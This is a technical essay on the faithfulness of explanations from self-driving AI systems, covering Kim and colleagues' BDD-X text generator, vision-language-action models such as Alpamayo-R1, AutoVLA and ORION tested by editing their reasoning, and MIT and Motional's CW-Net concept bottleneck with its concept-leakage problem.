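Kim and colleagues take the result for weak alignment as support for their text scores, but its lead over no alignment is five clips. With 250 clips and a success rate near 65%, the standard error of one percentage is

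$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{250}} \approx 0.030$$

or 3 points. For the difference between two such percentages, it is about 4.3 points if the samples are independent. The observed difference of 2 points is less than half of that, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +10.

All three versions explained the same clips, so the samples weren't independent, and a clip-by-clip comparison can be more sensitive. But even that wouldn't make the difference statistically significant here. In the case most favourable to weak alignment, the two versions got the same verdict on 245 clips and weak alignment won the other five. If each of those five were a coin toss, one version or the other would win all five one time in 16, or about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Any other split of the clips would make the evidence weaker. The ratings are compatible with weak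 alignment being better, making no difference or being slightly worse.

The judges rated over 90% of the descriptions of the car's actions correct in all three versions, but they rated about a third of the reasons wrong. Their ratings of the reasons were also lenient in one respect. They saw each reason without its description ("The car ... because the light is red"), so they couldn't mark it down for not fitting the action that the generator had described.

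Strong alignment got the lowest rating even though it has the tightest connection to the controller. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to "counterfactually important regions", such as a corner where there could have been a stop sign, and that this confuses the generator. The difference from the unaligned version is only four clips, which is too small to need an explanation. But if their explanation is right, it counts against using human ratings to test faithfulness, because the judges would be penalising the generator for attending to the same regions as the controller.

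### The same region, a different reason

Alignment controls which parts of the image the generator attends to. Kim and colleagues also argue that if the controller accelerates because it detects a green light, the text "must mention this evidence", but nothing in the training loss requires it to.

In the earlier case where the cone and the dark patch share a cell, if that cell has nearly all the attention, the context vector contains both the cone feature $c$ and the patch feature $p$. As in the toy controller, only $p$ affects the brakes. The generator receives the same two numbers but has its own learned weights for turning them into words. Annotators who see a car stop beside roadworks write about cones and hardly ever about the colour of the asphalt. Training could therefore give the word "cone" a score of, say, $5c + 0 \cdot p$. The generator would then cite the cone as the reason for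 stopping, even though the controller braked because of the patch.

In this example, the alignment is perfect. The strongly aligned generator uses the same 64 numbers as the controller, and the weakly aligned version would have a KL penalty of zero. Although the explanation draws on internal state, it is false. It would also score well because it matches what people wrote.

Kim and colleagues' diagram of their system shows how much the generator's explanations can vary for the same behavior. For what appears to be one slowing car, the weakly aligned version's explanation is that there is a stop sign ahead, and the strongly aligned version's is that the car is turning right. Both may be true of the scene, but perhaps at most one affected the braking, and attention to that part of the junction is consistent with either explanation.

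The sensor readings cause a similar problem. If the controller keeps braking because the car was already braking, no region of the image shows the reason. Annotators judged from the video and had little reason to write "because it was already slowing down", so the generator has hardly any examples of such explanations to learn from. The system can produce sentences that aren't in its training data, such as "because there are no obstructions in the lane ahead", but these also resemble what annotators write.

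Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering*, warn about a second model that learns which explanations users like. In their example, a faulty car stops whenever it rains, but the explaining model gives a red light as the reason because that sounds better. In BDD-X, the annotators' sentences push the model towards agreeable reasons from the start of training. Gomes and colleagues expect explanations to stay truthful if engineers build them into the main model instead of adding a second one. The cone example gives some reason to doubt this, because two outputs of one network can depend on different features as easily as the outputs of two networks can.

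### The human driver's reasons and the network's

Kim and colleagues use observers' rationalizations as reference texts because, they write, it is currently impossible to get human explanations of what the controller was "thinking". They defend these texts by arguing that the visible scene usually shows why a driver acted. For example, a sign ordering a right turn explains the turn, whatever the driver was thinking.

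That is a reasonable defence of BDD-X as a record of why people drive as they do. Using it to explain a network requires the further assumption, which Ben-Younes and colleagues state for their own system, that a network trained to imitate a human driver acts for the same reasons as the driver. De Haan and colleagues' dashboard light is a counterexample, because the network brakes for the light while the annotator writes "because a pedestrian is crossing". A generator trained on that sentence would learn to cite the pedestrian, which would hide the fault that an engineer most needs to find. Live commentary like that in SAX doesn't help, since it only records the human's reasons more accurately.

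The assumption also fails whenever the controller doesn't do what the human driver did. If the driver slowed down but the controller's output was to keep going, the annotator's sentence still describes slowing down. Training then rewards the generator for explaining an action that its controller didn't output. The average acceleration errors were 2.29 or more, so such mismatches can't have been rare.

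Kim and colleagues also argue that it is "a good sign" if alignment with the controller makes the sentences more like human ones. Such an improvement is some evidence that the controller attends to the kinds of things people mention. A simpler explanation is that the controller learned from human driving which regions tend to matter, so its map helps the generator find them. A map from a different controller, or from a human driver's eye movements, might have improved the sentences as much. Kim and colleagues propose adding drivers' gaze in future work, which could raise the scores without making the text any more faithful to the controller.

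Ben-Younes and colleagues tried to connect the explanation more closely to the controller. They point out that a red light, a pedestrian and a stop sign can all produce the same braking, so the reason can't be recovered from the controller's output alone. Their explanation module combines the planned path with features from the middle of the driving network and does not receive the images directly. They tested it on another dataset, in which annotators had chosen causes from a list, such as "stop for red light". Including the planned path raised average precision from 48.4% to 51.0%. But the correct answers were again the human driver's reasons, so the higher score shows closer agreement with the annotators.

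*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a systematic review, lists the 2018 system under "auxiliary explanations", which fits it better than "introspective". BDD-X has stayed in use longer than the system. *X-Blocks* (2026) describes it as a benchmark for explainable vehicles. XAITK's *Explainable AI self-driving controller*, a page in a collection of explanation software, recommends using the human texts in BDD-X to check the "correctness" of generated explanations. A match with those texts shows only that a person might have said the same thing.

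### Testing a sentence by changing the scene

An intervention test could have measured faithfulness, and it would have been fairly easy to run because the controller was frozen. Kim and colleagues left Kim and Canny's causal filter for future work. Even that filter would have tested only the attention map, because testing a sentence requires changing the thing it names.

To test the generator's explanation "because the light is red", a tester can edit the frames to make the light green and run the controller again. If the predicted braking barely changes, the explanation was wrong about this controller, even if it sounded sensible. As with blacked-out pixels, the tester also needs to make an equally large edit elsewhere for comparison. Running the same test on the unaligned generator's sentences would show whether alignment makes the named causes more accurate, which neither CIDEr-D nor the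 judges could show.

The edit needs a precise definition. For each intervention, *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a set of causal questions about driving scenes, records which object changes, how it changes (for example, whether it is removed or given a new state, position or speed), when it changes, what stays frozen and what changes as a consequence. Suppose a tester turns a red light green while the cars ahead are waiting at it. If the tester freezes those cars, the controller should still brake, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the light never mattered. If the cars drive off, the edit has changed two possible causes of the braking at once.

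Many BDD-X reasons are harder to test than a red light. To test "because the road is clear," a tester would have to add an obstacle, since there is nothing to remove. "Because traffic is moving freely" involves every car in view. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses a finite set of reasons defined by objects instead of open-ended text, which would make this kind of test much easier to run on a large scale.

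The tester could also plant a fault by training one controller with the dashboard light in view and another with it masked. The tester would then train a generator for each controller on the same sentences. If both generators produce "because a pedestrian is crossing" when their cars brake, the text reflects what annotators write about such scenes rather than what the controllers use.

Later work on BDD-X by Ben-Younes and colleagues and by Kühn and colleagues again scored generated sentences against the annotators' sentences. *SPHINX* (2026) reports an intervention, though on heatmaps and with a different driving system. It masked the brightest regions in 13 frames of one steering sequence, reran the controller and recorded the new steering. It concludes that its explanations capture the causes of the behaviour, but 13 frames from a single manoeuvre are weak evidence for that.

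## Do driving models that reason in language act on the reasons they give?

Kim and colleagues' text generator had no influence on the car, because it only read from a frozen controller. Many newer driving models, called vision-language-action (VLA) models, generate an explanation before planning a path, using largely the same network for both. If the path depends on the text, the text is one cause of the car's behaviour, and an engineer can read that part of the computation directly. Otherwise, the text is a rationalization, even though the model produces it before the car acts.

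### Text first, path first or side by side

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is built around a language model, which takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each turned into a list of numbers) and predicts the next one. An image encoder turns camera pictures into tokens of the same kind. In the NVIDIA model that *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes, a 448-by-280-pixel picture becomes 160 tokens, and the car's recent motion also becomes tokens. The model then generates text one token at a time. It can output a path by generating more tokens that represent movements, or a separate planner can compute the path from the language model's internal state.

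In a text-first model, the sequence contains images, motion, text and the path, in that order. The text can affect the path because it comes earlier. But the model can also use the images directly when it generates the path, so it doesn't have to use the text.

In a path-first model, the path exists before the text that explains it, so the text can't affect the path and is at best an accurate report. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) combines path-first and text-first generation. Its model first outputs planned manoeuvres, then generates text reasoning about them, and can revise them before it produces the final path. The text can therefore cause the revision, though not the initial plan.

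In the third arrangement, the model computes the text and the path separately from shared activations. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had to leave the OmniDrive model out of their tests in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* because its planner doesn't take the generated text as input. The text and path may still agree in such a model because they come from the same activations, but editing the text can't change the path.

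Designers could make the text the only cause of the planner's output by cutting the planner off from the images, but the text would leave out details the planner needs. Alpamayo-R1's explanations are about 40 tokens long, which is too short to give the exact position of a cyclist and the curve of every lane.

### Training can leave the text unused

The toy controller, which brakes for dark patches, shows why a text-first order isn't enough. Let $t$ be 1 if the generated text calls for braking and 0 otherwise, and let the braking command be

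$$b = 0.1 + 0.8\,(1-k)\,p + 0.8\,k\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 when there is a dark patch and $k$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the braking that depends on the text. Suppose that in the training data the text calls for braking exactly when there is a patch. Then $t$ always equals $p$, and the command is $0.1 + 0.8p$ whatever the value of $k$. A model that ignores its text ($k = 0$) has the same loss as one that relies on it completely ($k = 1$).

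Text and braking also agree perfectly in both models, so their agreement is no evidence about $k$. Editing the text measures $k$ directly. In a frame with a patch, replacing the text with an instruction to keep going lowers the braking from 0.9 to $0.9 - 0.8k$. Disagreement is more informative, because a car that keeps going after the text calls for braking isn't following the text.

### Alpamayo-R1

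Alpamayo-R1 is a text-first model. Its language model generates an explanation, and then a second network, the action expert, takes as input the numbers that the language model stored for the images, the motion and the text. The action expert outputs an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 steps of 0.1 seconds. The whole computation takes 99 milliseconds, 70 of which are spent generating the text.

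NVIDIA trained the explanations on 700,000 video segments with what it calls Chain of Causation labels. Each label combines a driving decision from a fixed list, such as "yield" or "in-lane nudge", with its causes. Human annotators first see only the two seconds before the decision and mark possible causes. Then they see the next six seconds, pick the decision and write a sentence that may cite only the causes already marked. Models such as GPT-5 produce most of the labels by a similar procedure, and NVIDIA aims for people to check about a tenth. Restricting the causes this way limits the hindsight that affected BDD-X, but the labels still give an observer's reasons for a human's driving.

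After training on these labels, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own texts and paths and receives rewards for good ones. One reward comes from a large language model that compares the text with the reference label on a scale from 0 to 5. Another checks consistency. A program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left", and works out from the text what the car is supposed to do. The reward is 1 if speed and steering both match and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA tested the rewards on a small version with 0.5 billion parameters:

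| Training | Path error | Reasoning score | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, the texts became much more like the reference explanations but matched the model's own paths less often, so judging explanations by their quality can be misleading. The consistency reward fixed the mismatch, but it depends only on the manoeuvre, so "slow down for the cone" and "slow down for the dark patch" earn the same reward if the car slows down.

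NVIDIA also compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version trained to output only paths. In difficult scenes, the best of Alpamayo-R1's six predicted paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.99 metres for the path-only version. In 75 simulated closed-loop scenes, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% (±2), compared with 17% (±3) for the path-only version. The claimed 25% reduction in close encounters is the difference between 4% (±3) and 3% (±2), which could easily be due to chance.

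Better driving doesn't show that a model's reasoning text explains how it drives. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance, whether or not it is faithful. On 200 scenes, they compared Alpamayo models from before and after reinforcement learning, and an annotator judged whether each text fitted the scene. The paths often improved even where the text stayed the same or got worse.

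### Hint-AD and SimLingo

*Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a language model to an existing end-to-end planner and generates captions from its perception, prediction and planning stages. The paper calls an explanation aligned if its generator uses the driving system's intermediate outputs, as Hint-AD's does, and declarative if its generator ignores them. This is close to Kim and colleagues' distinction between introspective explanations and rationalizations. Hint-AD's captions can draw on more of the planner's state than the 2018 system's could, but the planner still doesn't use them to choose a path. Gagvani and colleagues apply their criticism of extra outputs to both Hint-AD and Alpamayo-R1. An engineer testing a Hint-AD caption would have to change the shared activations and see whether the caption and the path change together.

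*SimLingo* (2025) tries to connect language and action through training. Its model drives in a simulator using only cameras and is trained partly on Action Dreaming, an instruction-following task. In the toy controller, when the road has no patch, an instruction to brake makes $t = 1$ and $p = 0$. If the correct response is to brake at 0.9, only $k = 1$ gives the right answer, so a controller that ignores the language no longer fits the training data.

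That is an advantage over training on explanations that always match the scene. But a model could learn to follow outside instructions without learning to act on the reasons it states itself. The training may not carry over to other kinds of language either. *CausalDriveBench* gave models 1,000 prompts that described a change to the scene, such as a different traffic light, and asked for a new path. SimLingo's path stayed essentially the same in 80% of cases, and the path of ORION, another VLA model, in 99%. However, most of the prompts asked what the car would have done over the past two seconds, which is a strange task for a planner.

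### What happens when someone edits the text

Manalu and colleagues ran the most direct test. They let four models generate their reasoning, changed it, and had the model compute the path again from the changed text with the same images and motion. They used 799 scenes from a dataset called DriveLM and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. The edits were:

- deleting the text
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length
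- swapping in a decision from another scene
- having a language model rewrite the decision as a different one, such as "nudge right" for "nudge left"
- contradicting the decision with a fixed template

Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so Manalu and colleagues also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shift in metres:

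| Model (scenes) | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Contradicted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION (DriveLM) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

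AutoVLA and ORION depended on having some text, but much less on what it meant. Deleting AutoVLA's reasoning moved its path more than reversing the stated decision did. Changing ORION's stated decision had no more effect than a paraphrase did.

*VLADriveBench* (2026) found something similar for ORION in closed-loop simulation on an empty city street. The experimenters wrote several texts meant to make the car brake and one meant to make it accelerate, and only the one for accelerating made it brake more than usual. They then took a text that ORION had generated before braking and inserted it at every step of another run. It shortened the planned distance in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. With its words shuffled into nonsense, the text shortened the distance in 81.4% of steps, by 0.43 metres on average. So the text affected ORION's planned path, but apparently not through its meaning.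 Without the shuffled version, the experiment would have looked like good evidence that ORION acts on its reasons.

Alpamayo-1.5, the newer NVIDIA model, is the clearest case of a path that responds to the meaning of the text. All three changes of decision moved the path by about half a metre or more. Deleting the text had almost no effect, perhaps because the images and motion usually lead to the same path. Removing one cause can have no effect even though contradicting it does, as with the cone and the asphalt, which are each enough to stop the car.

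According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 was trained only on labels, and Alpamayo-1.5 differs from it only by added reinforcement learning. If so, reinforcement learning made the model's path depend more on its written reasoning. This is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of models and doesn't show which reward was responsible.

The size of these effects is harder to judge. The strongest edit moved Alpamayo-1.5's path 19% as much as blanking the cameras did, and Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and action as weak. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because one sentence contains far less information than several cameras. It is better to compare the shift with the movement the edited text describes. A car at 10 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops after 25 metres, while one that keeps going covers 64 metres in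 6.4 seconds. If the path fully followed a change from "stop" to "go", its endpoint would move by nearly 40 metres. The average endpoint shift was 2.1 metres. But fully following a reversed nudge would move the endpoint only a metre or two, so this average could come from paths that followed the text fully in a few scenes or only slightly in many.

Earlier evidence is more limited. In *CausalDriveBench*, contradictory explanations did not change Alpamayo-1.5's path, but the test used only one scene. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that training models without reasoning changed their planning scores only slightly, while leaving out the car's motion and navigation data lowered the scores a lot. This shows that a model can learn to plan well without generating reasons, but a comparison of differently trained models can't show whether a model that generates reasons uses them.

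Few such tests exist for driving, and most are open-loop. They also need access to the model. Manalu and colleagues ran all four from published weights, which an outside researcher can't do with a company's private controller.

### AutoVLA matches its text without following it

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited texts matched the paths. For scenes in which a model's text described a planned move to the left or right, they recorded on which side of its starting line the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%). Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 (46%), about the rate expected by chance.

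AutoVLA looks far more trustworthy when the models are ranked by how well their text agrees with their path, but the order reverses when they are ranked by how much changing the stated decision changes the path. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as input, so its text and path may agree because both follow that instruction, even if neither affects the other.

The low figure for Alpamayo-1.5 may be partly due to the measurement. NVIDIA's labels define a nudge as a temporary shift, after which the car returns to its lane position. A car that nudges left around a parked van can be back in the middle of the lane when the path ends, and if the road bends right, it will end up to the right of where it started. The consistency score of 0.85 doesn't show whether the measurement is at fault, since it comes from a different model and a different rule.

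Foutter and colleagues argue that agreement between text and action is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. To check more than the final manoeuvre, they trained a second model, Pinocchio, to judge whether five pairs are consistent: scene and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and justification and path. They then used its judgements as a reward in training the planner. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, all five pairs were consistent in 61% of outputs, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The path error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Gemini scored these outputs and had also provided the labels used to train Pinocchio, so the gain partly reflects how well the planner learned Gemini's standards.

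The toy controller with $k = 0$ could pass all five checks. Foutter and colleagues concede that a fully consistent text can accompany an action computed some other way.

They also tested how the models responded to hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, edited into 66 scenes with Gemini. Their model gave an appropriate reason and a matching path in five scenes (7.6%), against three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. The difference is two scenes, which they present as a 1.6-fold improvement.

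### A text can cause the stop and still name the wrong reason

Suppose the model in the stopped car writes "Stop for the cone ahead", and changing "stop" to "continue" makes the car drive on. This shows that the written decision was a cause of the stop, but not that the cone was the reason for that decision. The model may have written "stop" because of the dark patch, and "for the cone" because its training labels usually mention cones near roadworks.

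None of the edits in Manalu and colleagues' study isolates the stated reason, because each changes the decision or the whole text. To test the reason, an engineer would remove the cone from the images, have the model write a new text, and see whether the word "stop" and the stop itself both disappear.

Manalu and colleagues removed objects that the models had named, in 104 to 164 cases per model. They used software that also erases shadows and reflections, which avoids the black shapes that complicate other tests. The models' new explanations never cited the missing object, so the mentions depended on the images. The paths depended less reliably on the named objects. In one scene, a stopped truck on the left evidently influenced what Alpamayo-1.5 wrote but hardly affected its path. The model had planned to nudge right because of the truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left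 for a vehicle entering from the right, yet its path stayed about the same.

Some developers are building models that don't reason in words. *LaST-VLA* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning can make planning worse in some scenes, and its model represents the intermediate steps as lists of numbers instead. Its planned path may well depend on those numbers more than AutoVLA's depends on its text, but an engineer can't read the numbers or edit them as sentences.

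## Can a controller be made to decide through named concepts?

A planner can produce an output that doesn't follow its written reasoning, because it also receives the images. A concept bottleneck prevents the final stage from using the images directly. The network first predicts a short list of named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and the final stage computes the driving output from those predictions alone. DeepDriving had a similar structure, with 13 named angles and distances, but people wrote its final stage by hand, whereas training usually sets the weights of both stages in a concept bottleneck.

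Concept bottlenecks are most common in image classification. A bird classifier, for example, might first predict that the eyes are black, the tail is pointed and the wings are grey, then work out the species from those answers. In general, one part of the network turns the input $x$ into scores $c = g(x)$, with one score between 0 and 1 for each concept, and another part turns the scores into an output $y = f(c)$. Training can adjust both parts together by minimising

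$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concepts}}$$

where the first term penalises wrong outputs, the second penalises scores that differ from the concept labels, and $\lambda$ sets how much the labels matter. Unlike the loss of an ordinary end-to-end model, this one directly rewards the network for having units that people can name.

Suppose the car on the quiet street has a bottleneck with two concepts, "approaching stopped vehicle" ($v$) and "close to cyclist" ($q$). The final stage gives stopping a score of $4v + 3q$ and driving on a fixed score of 2, and the car does whichever scores higher. At the cone, $v$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.1, so stopping scores 3.5 and the car stops. An engineer can find out which concept caused the stop by intervening on each one and recalculating the score. Stopping still scores 3.2 if $q$ is set to 0, but only 0.3 if $v$ is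 set to 0 instead, in which case the car drives on. The stopped-vehicle concept therefore caused the stop.

But the engineer needs the weights as well as the scores. If the weight on $q$ were 0 instead of 3, a dashboard could show "close to cyclist" at 0.9 while the cyclist had no effect on the car, like the cone in the toy controller.

### CW-Net

In September 2026, Eoin Kenny and eight colleagues from MIT and the self-driving company Motional published the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), a concept bottleneck for a real car, in the *Nature* paper *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how they inserted it into the middle of an existing planner, which processes camera and lidar data into a summary of the surroundings, decides what to do next and outputs a path.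 CW-Net reads the planner's internal state, turns it into concept scores, and forces the last part of the planner to use those scores. The car can show the driver the scores as it outputs the path.

In the main version, that last part scores a set of possible paths, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. To choose between them, it needs inputs that differ from path to path. The concept scores might differ, so that "close to cyclist" is high for a path that passes near a cyclist and low for one that stops short. Or the last part might also receive a description of each path, in which case the concepts aren't its only input. Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the final decision-making system acts only on the concepts.

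Kenny and colleagues trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each with several labelled concepts. People can't have written most of those labels, because at ten seconds a scene the job would take one person about 180 years of full-time work. A program probably applied written rules to recorded data, for instance by marking a scene as "close to cyclist" whenever a cyclist was within some distance of the car. If so, each label is a hand-designed feature, but the score CW-Net outputs is still a learned estimate of it.

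The Rundown notes that the paper's supplementary results show errors in concept classification. Such errors make reports of rare concepts especially unreliable. Suppose a cyclist is close by in 1% of frames and the classifier is right 95% of the time, whether or not there is one. In 10,000 frames, it would correctly report 95 of the 100 cyclists but also report 495 that weren't there. Only about one "close to cyclist" message in six would be true, even though the classifier's overall accuracy is 95%.

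### Does the wrapped planner drive like the original?

Kenny and colleagues also designed CW-Net to copy the decisions of the planner it is attached to, so that adding concepts wouldn't make the driving worse. MIT News reports that driving performance didn't change. Tomov puts the difference in driving capability at less than 1%, but he compares CW-Net with leading driving algorithms, not specifically with the same planner before the change.

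Two planners can also behave differently even when their average scores are close. Suppose the original planner fails in 50 of 1,000 test scenes and the wrapped version fails in 55. Their success rates differ by half a percentage point, but if they never fail in the same scene, their outcomes differ in 105 scenes.

CW-Net's explanations apply to the wrapped planner, which is a different planner from the original because its last stage has to work from concept scores. MIT News writes that CW-Net works "without altering the original deep learning model", which is true in the sense that the original still exists and can still be used. But if a company tests the wrapped version and then deploys the original, the explanations from testing describe a different planner from the one on the road. Deploying the wrapped version avoids this problem.

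### The car that kept stopping at a cone

On Motional's private test track, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the reason. But the car still stopped after someone removed the cone. The CW-Net display showed the concept "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no stopped vehicle. Tomov interprets this as the planner "hallucinating" a vehicle because of its training data. He adds that the explanation helped the team predict the behaviour and eventually fix it.

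Removing the cone is a proper intervention, and it shows that the car could stop without one. But the cone might also have been enough by itself to make the car stop. Putting it on an empty stretch of track that the car normally drives through would have tested that.

The driver's theory was already doubtful once the cone was gone, even without CW-Net. The display provided a better second guess. An engineer could start by asking what makes the planner's internal state at that spot resemble its state behind a stopped car, instead of searching the whole scene and the ego state for the cause.

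The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" was high on the track even though no stopped vehicle was there. A shadow, the shape of the road, or a faulty detection earlier in the system might have raised it. So might the car's own slowing down, which nearly always accompanies a stopped vehicle in recorded driving. The named concept narrows the question from why the car stopped to why the score was high, but that question still needs an answer. An engineer can investigate it by changing one thing at a time and watching the score.

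### The cyclist the planner couldn't see

In another test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist. The safety driver took this as evidence that the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the "close to cyclist" score stayed low, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate emergency braking system had overridden it when the car got too close.

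According to The Rundown, whose account draws on the paper, the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't set up to take cyclists as input. This reconciles MIT News's statement that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist with Tomov's statement that the car did detect the cyclist properly.

This is the best argument for reading concepts from the planner's internal state. A separate program that looked for cyclists in the camera images would have found this one and displayed "cyclist" as the car stopped, which would have seemed to confirm the driver's false belief. A generator trained on annotators' sentences, like the one Kim and colleagues built, would very likely have written that the car stopped because a cyclist was in the way. Either explanation would have been plausible, and a driver who believed it might have relied on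 a planner that was steering at the cyclist.

However, a low score is weaker evidence than it seems. If the internal state contains no information about cyclists, the best a trained classifier can do is give every frame the same score, equal to the label's frequency in the training frames. If cyclists are close by in 1% of those frames, the score would be 0.01 whether the road is empty or a cyclist is directly ahead. A driver would learn the most from seeing that the score didn't rise as a cyclist got nearer.

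The score would not always be so helpful. Cyclists tend to appear along with other things, such as cycle lanes and slow traffic. If the planner's internal state includes a cycle lane but no information about cyclists, the classifier can still learn to raise the "close to cyclist" score there. The driver would then see a moderately high score in the places where the missing information is most dangerous.

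Anyone who read the list of the planner's inputs would have found this fault, and Tomov describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. The display was still useful to the safety driver, because a driver doesn't normally have that list in mind while driving. Finding a fault that isn't written down anywhere would be a stronger demonstration for engineers.

### Did the explanations help people predict the car?

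Kim and colleagues argued in 2018 that introspective explanations should help people anticipate what a car will do, but they didn't test it. Kenny and colleagues did, first with the safety driver on the track and then in online studies with recorded scenes from Las Vegas. According to The Rundown, one study had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another, on situational awareness, had 99 people who passed attention checks, and compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. Participants predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, and in the larger study this also held during surprising events.

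Speed and steering are a sensible comparison because they are relevant to what the car will do next. To help, the concepts had to add something beyond a reading of the car's current motion, whereas any extra information might have helped compared with a blank screen.

MIT News calls the improvement in these online studies significant without giving its size, and with these numbers only fairly large effects would be easy to detect. If half of the 99 participants saw concepts and half saw speed and steering, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

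$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{49.5}} \approx 0.56$$

standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect. It could have detected a smaller one if everyone saw both displays. With nine experts, even a design in which each person saw both would need an effect of about one standard deviation, so results for the experts alone should be treated as a first indication.

The larger study's test was open-loop because, according to The Rundown, a person was driving when Motional recorded the public-road scenes. The study also measures predictions by people who were watching a screen and not controlling a car. It does not test whether a safety driver would react soon enough to prevent a crash, and The Rundown notes that nobody has established that CW-Net reduces crashes.

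Better prediction isn't evidence that the concepts are faithful, either. Cars usually brake behind stopped vehicles, so "approaching stopped vehicle" would help people predict braking even if a separate program had computed it from the images. Researchers could test whether the connection to the planner matters by showing one group CW-Net's scores and another group the output of such a program. Both groups should predict about equally well in ordinary scenes. But in scenes like the one with the cyclist, where the planner and the perception software disagree, only the first group would have reason to expect the planner's mistake.

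### One link in the chain

Kenny describes CW-Net as "causally faithful in how it makes decisions" and says this gives certain guarantees. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking, and the system can show which one.

The cyclist case from the same experiments is a counterexample. The emergency system braked the car on its own, without any concept triggering it. Tomov's statement is true of the planner but not of the car as a whole, and the passenger experiences only what the car does. Most self-driving cars have a safety layer that can override the planner, so a display that shows only the planner's concepts will sometimes describe a decision the car didn't carry out. A message such as "emergency braking active" would fix this fairly easily.

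In the planner, the scene affects the internal state, which affects the concept scores, which in turn affect the path. The design guarantees the last step, provided that the final stage has no other input. Written reasoning like AutoVLA's has no such guarantee of affecting the path.

The guarantee doesn't cover how the network computes a score. It derives the "approaching stopped vehicle" score from its internal state through an ordinary learned computation, which is as hard to interpret as any other in the network. We can therefore be certain that this score made the car stop and still be wrong to say that the car stopped because it detected a vehicle.

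*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* sets out two conditions for such explanations to be faithful. The network has to detect the concepts properly, and each score has to represent only what its name means. The structure of a bottleneck ensures neither. In the cone case, people could notice that the first condition had failed because they could see there was no vehicle on the road, but a failure of the second condition is harder to spot.

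### Concept leakage

When a concept score carries information that its name doesn't mention, and the final stage uses that information, researchers call it leakage. Suppose a planner brakes for stopped vehicles and also, because of a quirk in its training, for dark patches of asphalt. An engineer wraps it in a bottleneck with a single concept, "approaching stopped vehicle", and trains the wrapped version to copy the original's braking. There is no concept for patches. Training can produce these scores:

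| Scene | Stopped-vehicle score | Correct if rounded to 0 or 1? | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0.1 | yes | no |
| Dark patch | 0.3 | yes | yes |
| Stopped vehicle | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Vehicle and patch | 0.9 | yes | yes |

The final stage has learned to brake whenever the score is above 0.2. The wrapped planner copies the original perfectly, and the concept is 100% accurate by the usual measure, which counts a score below 0.5 as "no". But the dark patch still controls the brakes through the score labelled "approaching stopped vehicle".

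Training can favor this leakage. In a frame with a patch and no vehicle, raising the concept score $c$ from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the concept slightly less accurate and increases a standard concept loss, $-\ln(1-c)$, from 0.11 to 0.36. If the original planner brakes at 0.9 in that frame and the copy stays at 0.1 without the leakage, the squared error is 0.64. With equal weights on both losses, leakage that eliminates this error lowers the total loss, because it removes 0.64 and adds only 0.25.

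The engineer's intervention doesn't reveal the leak. In the frame with the patch, setting the score to 0 releases the brakes, so the score did cause the stop. The engineer would reasonably conclude that the planner had detected a faint sign of a vehicle, because nothing in the bottleneck indicates that the asphalt affected the score.

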